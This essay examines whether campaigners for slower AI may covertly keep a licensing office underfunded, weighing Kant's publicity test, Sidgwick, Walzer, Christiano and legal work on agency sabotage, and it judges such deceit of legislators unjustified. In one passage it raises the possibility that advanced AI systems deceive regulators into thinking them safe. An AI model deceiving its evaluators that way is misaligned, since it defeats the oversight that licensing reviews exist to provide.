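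A short-staffed office might also approve models on less evidence, although there is little direct proof that licensing offices do this. It could accept a developer's own safety report instead of testing the model, or rely on outside researchers whose access the company controlled. Sam Altman promised such researchers "employee level" access to OpenAI's work, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive. A licence granted on such evidence could be worse than none, because customers and officials would reasonably assume someone had checked the model.

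A queue may even discourage developers from improving a model while they wait, if a significant change would mean a new application and a new place in line. OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards after its evaluations found a specific danger. Developers need such information about a model's dangers to make good use of extra time, and an underfunded office would provide very little of it.

### Paying for a demanding review instead

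Congress could also slow releases by funding an office to examine each AI model thoroughly. In the queueing model, a single team that can finish 27 reviews a year spends about two weeks on each, but the average application takes four months from start to finish because it spends most of that time waiting for review.

If the office instead had twelve teams, each averaging four months per review, the same 24 applications a year would wait an average of only about four days for a free team. Developers would wait roughly as long in total for a decision, but reviewers would have spent nearly all of that time testing the model. At the Institute for Progress' rates, a single five-person team would cost $2.3 million a year and twelve would cost about $27 million. The larger sum is about what the president requested for CAISI for fiscal 2027, although CAISI also has other work to do.

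A well-funded office could ask for changes, refuse a model for a stated reason and shorten its reviews if rivals caught up. In the 2023 debate, Manheim proposed a similar agency, which would fast-track small models and new uses of existing ones but watch frontier models closely. Developers would presumably fight long reviews, but at least one has accepted that it should have to justify its work in advance. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September 2026 that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. A well-staffed office could check those documents before the model was finished.

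Four months of review would still be longer than the lead by Raschka's measure, so the office would have to weigh each extra test against the chance that customers would turn to Chinese models. Reviewers could also make mistakes. Astral Codex Ten points out that advanced systems might trick regulators into thinking them safe. If that is likely, an office that cannot approve anything might block the public release of a dangerous model that a careful review would approve. But a system capable of such deception might also do harm inside the company that built it, before the company applied for a licence.

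## Whether advocates may hide the aim of delay

A campaigner who hoped that an underfunded licensing agency would slow AI would have to decide how much of that aim to tell legislators. Many legislators who wanted models tested would vote to fund the agency or drop the bill if they learned that one of its supporters was counting on a shortage of staff, so the plan works best if they don't find out.

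### Four ways to campaign

People lie when they say something they believe to be false so that others will believe it. They can also mislead without saying anything false, by letting listeners draw a wrong conclusion. The table applies this distinction to campaigners who want AI to advance more slowly.

| What the campaigner does | What a legislator may wrongly believe | How honest it is |
|---|---|---|
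| Asks openly for a slowdown | Nothing | Honest |
| Asks for a licence and takes no position on the office's budget | Perhaps that the campaigner has no wider aim | Ordinary political silence |
| Asks for a licence and privately lobbies against the budget | That the campaigner wants the office to work | Misleading, perhaps without a lie |
| Tells lawmakers the office will be prompt while working to prevent it | That licences will come quickly | Lying |

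It is normal for advocates to say nothing about the agency's budget, because few groups take a position on everything a law needs, and different committees handle the money. Privately hoping that Congress forgets to fund the agency deceives nobody. But if a senator asks an advocate whether they want the agency to have enough staff, an evasive answer starts to mislead.

A campaigner who lobbies against the agency's budget might tell a committee that frontier models need careful testing, and tell an appropriator that the testing office should get no funding. Both statements could be sincere if the campaigner values testing but values delay more. The committee would still be misled about what the campaigner was doing.

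Misleading legislators differs little from lying to them here. Instead of promising quick decisions, a careful campaigner could point out that the bill sets a 90-day deadline, which would be true but would deceive legislators just as well. The difference matters more in law, because a false statement to a congressional committee can be a crime, and prosecutors find it much harder to charge someone over a literally true one.

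It also matters whether campaigners hide a motive or a plan. A trade union may support a safety rule partly because it protects jobs, and legislators can still judge the safety argument on its merits. Similarly, a campaigner who wants models tested and also welcomes the delay gives Congress a real reason to act. But if campaigners call for tests while working to prevent them, their stated reason will prove false if the plan succeeds. The 2022 forum proposal would mainly have hidden a motive, because its committee on bias would have had real work to do.

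### Kant's publicity test

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political conduct in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Actions that affect other people's rights are wrong, he wrote, "if the maxims from which they follow are inconsistent with publicity". A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. Kant reasoned that if a plan has to stay secret because everyone would resist it, the reason for their resistance must be that the plan threatens them with injustice.

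The test applies to a licence because the law would stop companies from selling a product until an official decides. Those companies have a fair claim to a decision, and legislators have a fair claim to know what they are voting for. The campaigner's maxim would be something like "I will support a licence and secretly keep the agency too underfunded to grant one, so that AI advances more slowly." If the campaigner announced this before the vote, legislators who wanted testing would add money or user fees, and developers would repeatedly cite the announcement. Announcing the plan would defeat it, so it fails the test. A false promise of quick decisions fails even more plainly, because nobody would believe a promise from someone who had announced they would break it.

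An open call for a slowdown passes Kant's publicity test because it works by being announced. A group that supported a licence and left the budget to others would also pass, since it could say so on its website without hurting its campaign. Kant called the test "merely negative", so passing it doesn't prove either campaign right. A bad policy can pass if its backers are strong enough to ignore the protests that follow its announcement.

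Kant also offers a positive principle in *The Harmony Of Politics With Morals*, the appendix that contains the test. He says plans that must be public to succeed agree with both right and politics. Grace's case for mutual restraint between countries is close to this principle, because it depends on rivals knowing about the restraint and the reason for it.

### How precisely to describe the plan

The result of Kant's test depends on how one words the maxim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of police who announce the date of a raid on the mafia. The gangsters would hide, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. The same policy easily survives publication if it is worded as a general rule that police may carry out some raids without warning. The legal philosopher David Luban pointed out in *The Publicity Principle* (1996) that the more specific a maxim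 is, the more likely publicity is to defeat it. Kant did not explain how specific a maxim should be.

A defender of covert underfunding could therefore try a more general rule, such as "Campaigners may promote one legitimate aim to serve another." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a similar rule for judges who pursue peace while letting people think they are pursuing justice, and concludes that publishing the rule would not defeat its purpose.

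This argument works less well for lobbying. Gangsters who know that police make surprise raids still don't know when to hide, but a legislator who knew that campaigners made a practice of hiding the aim of delay could write the funding into the licensing bill. Legislatures have also debated police powers, and courts supervise how officers use them. The encyclopedia similarly says that American agencies can defensibly refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists if people can publicly debate the grounds for refusing and somebody checks how officials apply them. Lobbyists have no similar permission to mislead Congress about a budget.

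Luban also suggested that when publicity defeats a plan, this is a sign of injustice only if the people who would stop it have at least partly good moral reasons. A developer's wish to sell its model sooner is a fairly weak reason, though the company could reasonably object to a law that demanded a licence nobody could issue. Legislators would have a better reason, because they agreed to a ban in exchange for a review that the campaigner is quietly taking away. That seems enough to make the plan's defeat a sign of injustice, even if industry money was the main cause of it.

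### Sidgwick and Walzer on secrecy and guilt

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it could be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, as he explained in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He was a utilitarian, who judged actions by how much happiness they produce. A lie might do good if lies were rare, but if people generally accepted such lies, the feeling against lying would fade and many more people would lie. He concluded that those who understood this should keep the doctrine itself fairly secret. Luban called this view "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

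Covert underfunding might be acceptable on this view if one group did it once and nobody ever knew. But many groups in Washington think their cause is exceptional, and each could reason the same way. Sidgwick himself accepted that in a community of enlightened utilitarians, nobody could justify making a false statement while admitting that it would be harmful for others in the same position to make it. Adrian Piper, a philosopher whom the encyclopedia cites, added that even such a community would have trouble cooperating, because its members could not predict which promises others would keep. Legislators who trade votes for provisions in a bill would have the same trouble.

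Other philosophers reject secret moral rules altogether. Hooker's *Publicity in morality* (2010) replies to Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who had attacked his view that moral rules must be suitable for teaching openly and for justifying one's conduct to others. A campaigner who had deceived a legislator could hardly use Sidgwick's rule to justify the plan to that legislator.

Michael Walzer offered a different defence of wrongdoing in a 1973 essay on "dirty hands". In one of his examples, a political leader orders the torture of a prisoner to find bombs hidden around a city. Walzer thought this might be the right decision and still leave the leader guilty of a moral crime. He wanted such leaders to feel that guilt, and he admired the assassins in a play by Albert Camus who accept that they must die because they have killed.

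A lobbyist who followed Walzer would have to confess afterwards and accept the consequences, which is nearly the opposite of Sidgwick's advice. Walzer's leader holds an office and has to decide for other people, whereas a campaign group has no such duty and can leave the decision to elected legislators.

### Whether the risk of extinction excuses deceit

Some advocates might reply that ordinary rules about honesty don't apply when everyone could die. Even then, deceit makes sense only if the plan needs secrecy, open methods would fail, and the advocate's estimates are roughly right.

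A majority that wants to block approvals has no need for secrecy. Congress cut off horse inspections after an open debate and recorded votes. Without a majority, campaigners would have to keep the secret through one budget after another. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year that a message leaks or a colleague talks. The chance that the secret lasts five years is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

In the queueing model above, the underfunded office took five years to build up a one-year wait, so the plan would probably become public before the delays were long. The 20 per cent yearly chance of exposure is an invented figure. At 5 per cent, the chance of the plan staying secret for five years rises to 77 per cent.

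It is too early to say that open methods have failed. Members of Congress have drafted the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Neither is law, and someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years could reasonably think Congress too slow. But the covert plan also requires Congress to pass a licensing law, and a backlog would then take time to form.

The estimates are the hardest part. Let *s* be the chance that the secret holds, *d* the fall in the risk of extinction if it does, and *b* the rise in that risk if exposure discredits the people campaigning for better rules. On average the deception helps only if

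*s* × *d* > (1 − *s*) × *b*.

If *s* is 0.33, the benefit has to be about twice as large as the harm. Nobody can measure either one well, and there is reason to think the benefit is small, since developers could keep using unreleased models to build better ones. The size of the catastrophe doesn't help the case much because it increases both sides of the inequality. Also, if ten groups each make their own estimate, the most optimistic one can go ahead with the plan even if the other nine think it would do harm.

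*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, an autumn 2023 essay by Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe, argues that people should be honest about grave matters even if they think honesty increases the danger. But most of its reasons are about consequences. It says lies do more unintended damage than people expect, mislead possible allies and encourage colleagues to lie. Someone who predicted different consequences might not be persuaded.

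### Acting as if everyone will know

In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes a rule for people who judge actions by their results. When he considers an action, he imagines that choosing it will cause everyone to know he is the kind of person who would choose it, and he weighs the effects of that knowledge along with the action's other good and bad effects. This resembles Kant's test, but the imagined publicity counts against an action without ruling it out. He says he would probably lie if someone asked him about a secret and refusing to answer would give it away.

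Under this rule, a campaigner would have to consider what would have happened if legislators had known about the plan from the beginning. Legislators would probably not have passed the licensing law without securing the agency's funding, so most of the expected benefit disappears.

Christiano also doubts that a low chance of discovery makes much difference. If people catch a certain kind of bad behaviour 5 per cent of the time instead of 50, he expects them to react roughly ten times as strongly when they do. This is because they have few other chances to learn about the person's character and need a larger penalty to discourage the behaviour. The average penalty is then the same, since 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 × 1. Real reactions are unlikely to be this proportional, but a secret scheme to paralyse a safety agency would look worse than an ordinary broken promise.

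A forum post, *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, raises a difficulty for Christiano. We find it easier to trust someone who abhors lying than someone who avoids it to protect their reputation, and we may suspect a person whose integrity rests purely on calculation. This is a particular problem for groups that think extinction outweighs almost everything else. A senator who took them at their word might conclude that they would lie whenever they expected it to do more good than harm, so a firm refusal to deceive probably helps them more than it helps most lobbyists.

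### Officials who disable their own agencies

Law professors have studied similar conduct by presidents and the officials they appoint. In *Administrative Sabotage*, Noll says an agency commits sabotage when it deliberately tries to kill or nullify a programme Congress has told it to run. As a congressman, Mick Mulvaney sponsored a bill to abolish the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. He became its acting head in 2017 and declined to request any money for it.

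Sabotage differs from slow work in its intent. Noll calls it slacking when the tax agency refuses to carry out audits that Congress has ordered and funded. If the agency also fires everyone able to do them, that is sabotage as well, because a later head could not easily restart the audits. An AI office whose managers were merely cautious would not fit the definition of sabotage, but one whose managers left posts empty so that nobody could get a licence probably would. Those officials would have left the ban on unlicensed releases in force while removing the way to comply with it.

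Noll thinks sabotage is undemocratic because it puts a president's wishes above a law that had to win support from many legislators with competing interests. Mulvaney defended his changes by saying elections have consequences. Noll answers that Congress as a whole represents practically the same number of voters as the president, and that a president can win with as little as a quarter of the national electorate.

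Noll allows for extraordinary exceptions, and imagines a president before the Civil War who deliberately undermined the Fugitive Slave Act. An advocate who feared human extinction from AI might claim the same exception, but that danger is a forecast on which informed people disagree, while slavery was an injustice anyone could see happening. If disputed forecasts justified an exception, many officials could claim one.

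In *Structural Deregulation*, Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs describe how presidents weaken agencies by leaving them understaffed, moving their resources elsewhere or giving them busywork. When an agency repeals a rule openly, it usually has to follow a public procedure, and opponents can sue. Freeman and Jacobs consider the loss of staff and expertise "stealthier" and harder to undo, because the next president needs time to rebuild them. They found milder examples under Nixon and Reagan and warned that a president of any party could use the same methods. In *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'* (2025), they applied the idea to Trump's second administration.

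The point about rebuilding applies strongly to AI, where the government competes with rich companies for a few specialists. If advocates helped empty the office and later wanted real reviews, there might be nobody to do them.

These legal arguments fit private campaigners less well. Noll's view depends on the idea that an agency works for Congress, and lobbyists do not work for Congress. Kogelmann's *Secret Government* describes a version of the publicity principle that forbids public officials to hide the reasons for their policies. That version would also leave lobbyists free to keep their reasons private. But a lobbyist who persuaded officials to keep an office empty would be asking them to break a duty, even though the lobbyist does not have that duty.

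### Agencies designed by their opponents

Underfunding is also a fairly normal part of American politics. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that groups that lose the fight over whether to create an agency still help design it, and that they "want structures that work against effective performance" (quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on his work). When Congress created the federal workplace safety agency, business groups obtained a fragmented structure that made its work harder. An agency's supporters weaken it too, by writing rigid rules so that a future government cannot easily redirect it.

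Even if business groups routinely cripple agencies, that does not justify campaigners for slower AI in doing so covertly. Everyone knows the business groups are opponents, so supporters of a strong agency can discount what they say and bargain with them over each provision. A covert underfunder would join those discussions as a supporter and hear the others' plans, and the others would have no reason to be on guard.

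Compulsory licensing would also reverse the usual positions, with developers wanting the agency to have plenty of staff and some of the people who had campaigned for it wanting it to have no staff. Moe thought an agency's earliest choices usually last longer and matter more than later ones, so a deception at that stage could do damage for years.

### When Congress does it openly

Most of these objections are weaker if Congress votes openly to require a licence and fund no reviews. An appropriations rider is a law, like the one that created the licensing requirement, and Congress is entitled to change its mind. Voters can find out who supported the rider. The plan also passes Kant's test, in the limited sense that it worked even though its backers announced it.

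Some votes are more open than others, though, as the horse and embryo riders show. One chamber can also keep a new office empty by refusing to agree to a budget, even if the other chamber and the president want to fund it. This is lawful, but it is much weaker evidence of what a majority wants.

An open vote does not help applicants either. As with gun rights, developers could still apply under the law, but nobody would consider their applications. A moratorium on releases would be more honest with developers, because they would know that they could not release their models and legislators would have to defend the ban as a ban. A rider's supporters have to win again every year, which is an advantage over a permanent ban, but Congress could get the same advantage by giving a moratorium an end date.

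### Accusations of hidden motives

AI safety advocates already face accusations that they hide what they want. Leahy and Gabe wrote that many people they spoke to thought it would be best to stop progress towards AGI but considered this infeasible. These people promoted weaker policies and avoided outright lies, but didn't mention that they favored a stop. Their essay argues that people who hide their beliefs are lying if others will predictably end up believing something false.

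Its main example was support for responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Leahy and Gabe complained that others cited this support to tell them that most of the field opposed a stop. They singled out Christiano for his silence. That October, Christiano wrote that a united world could reduce the risk further with a long, well-enforced global pause.

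Commenters on the EA Forum thought the essay used the word "lying" too broadly. One compared the advocates to someone who prefers a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass. Such a campaign is honest unless the person denies wanting $20. An animal advocate argued that other social movements would have made no progress without such compromises. Another commenter wondered whether most of the advocates accused of lying even believed that all progress should stop, and worried that people would start to treat real disagreement as secret dishonesty.

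One reader was more sympathetic to the accusation because of a Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's old warning that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but then turned to jobs, and Altman replied about jobs too. Gary Marcus, another witness, told the senators that employment was not Altman's worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". The reader called this a lie of omission and argued that anyone who sees a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe should say so fully when elected representatives ask.

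The minimum-wage comparison is a good defence of people who ask for less than they want, but not of someone who campaigns for a $15 minimum and then secretly lobbies to cut off funding for the inspectors who enforce it. If a similar plan in AI policy became public, critics would probably accuse every group that had supported a licence of the same thing, including those that sincerely wanted models tested.

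No such plan has come to light in AI policy, so there is little direct evidence of how much trust advocates would lose if one were exposed. The Democrats' decision to break off talks on faster energy permits gives some indication, but the comparison is imperfect because the Interior Department had made little effort to hide its hostility to wind power. Hiding the plan would also make the relationship harder to repair, since legislators would wonder what else their allies had not told them.

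### The September 2026 letter to the Senate

On 16 September 2026, a coalition of 20 organisations and five individuals, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote to Senate leaders about AI legislation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked for binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits before companies deploy models, whether internally or to the public. It also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

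The signatories openly gave the reason that Borlaug's 2022 plan would have kept in the background, telling senators that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They also called their demands a minimum, making clear that the letter was not a complete list of what they wanted.

In the letter, the coalition doesn't ask for a slowdown or mention the budget of whichever agency would set the standards. Short letters usually omit such details, and nothing in this one suggests a plan to leave the agency without money. Still, the coalition could easily have asked for enough staff, which would have given suspicious senators some evidence that the signatories wanted the standards to work.

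Some signatories do want AI to advance more slowly and have said so publicly. The Future of Life Institute organised an open letter in 2023 that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Malo Bourgon, who signed as an individual, works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has called for an international halt. A senator could find out what either organisation wants in a few minutes.
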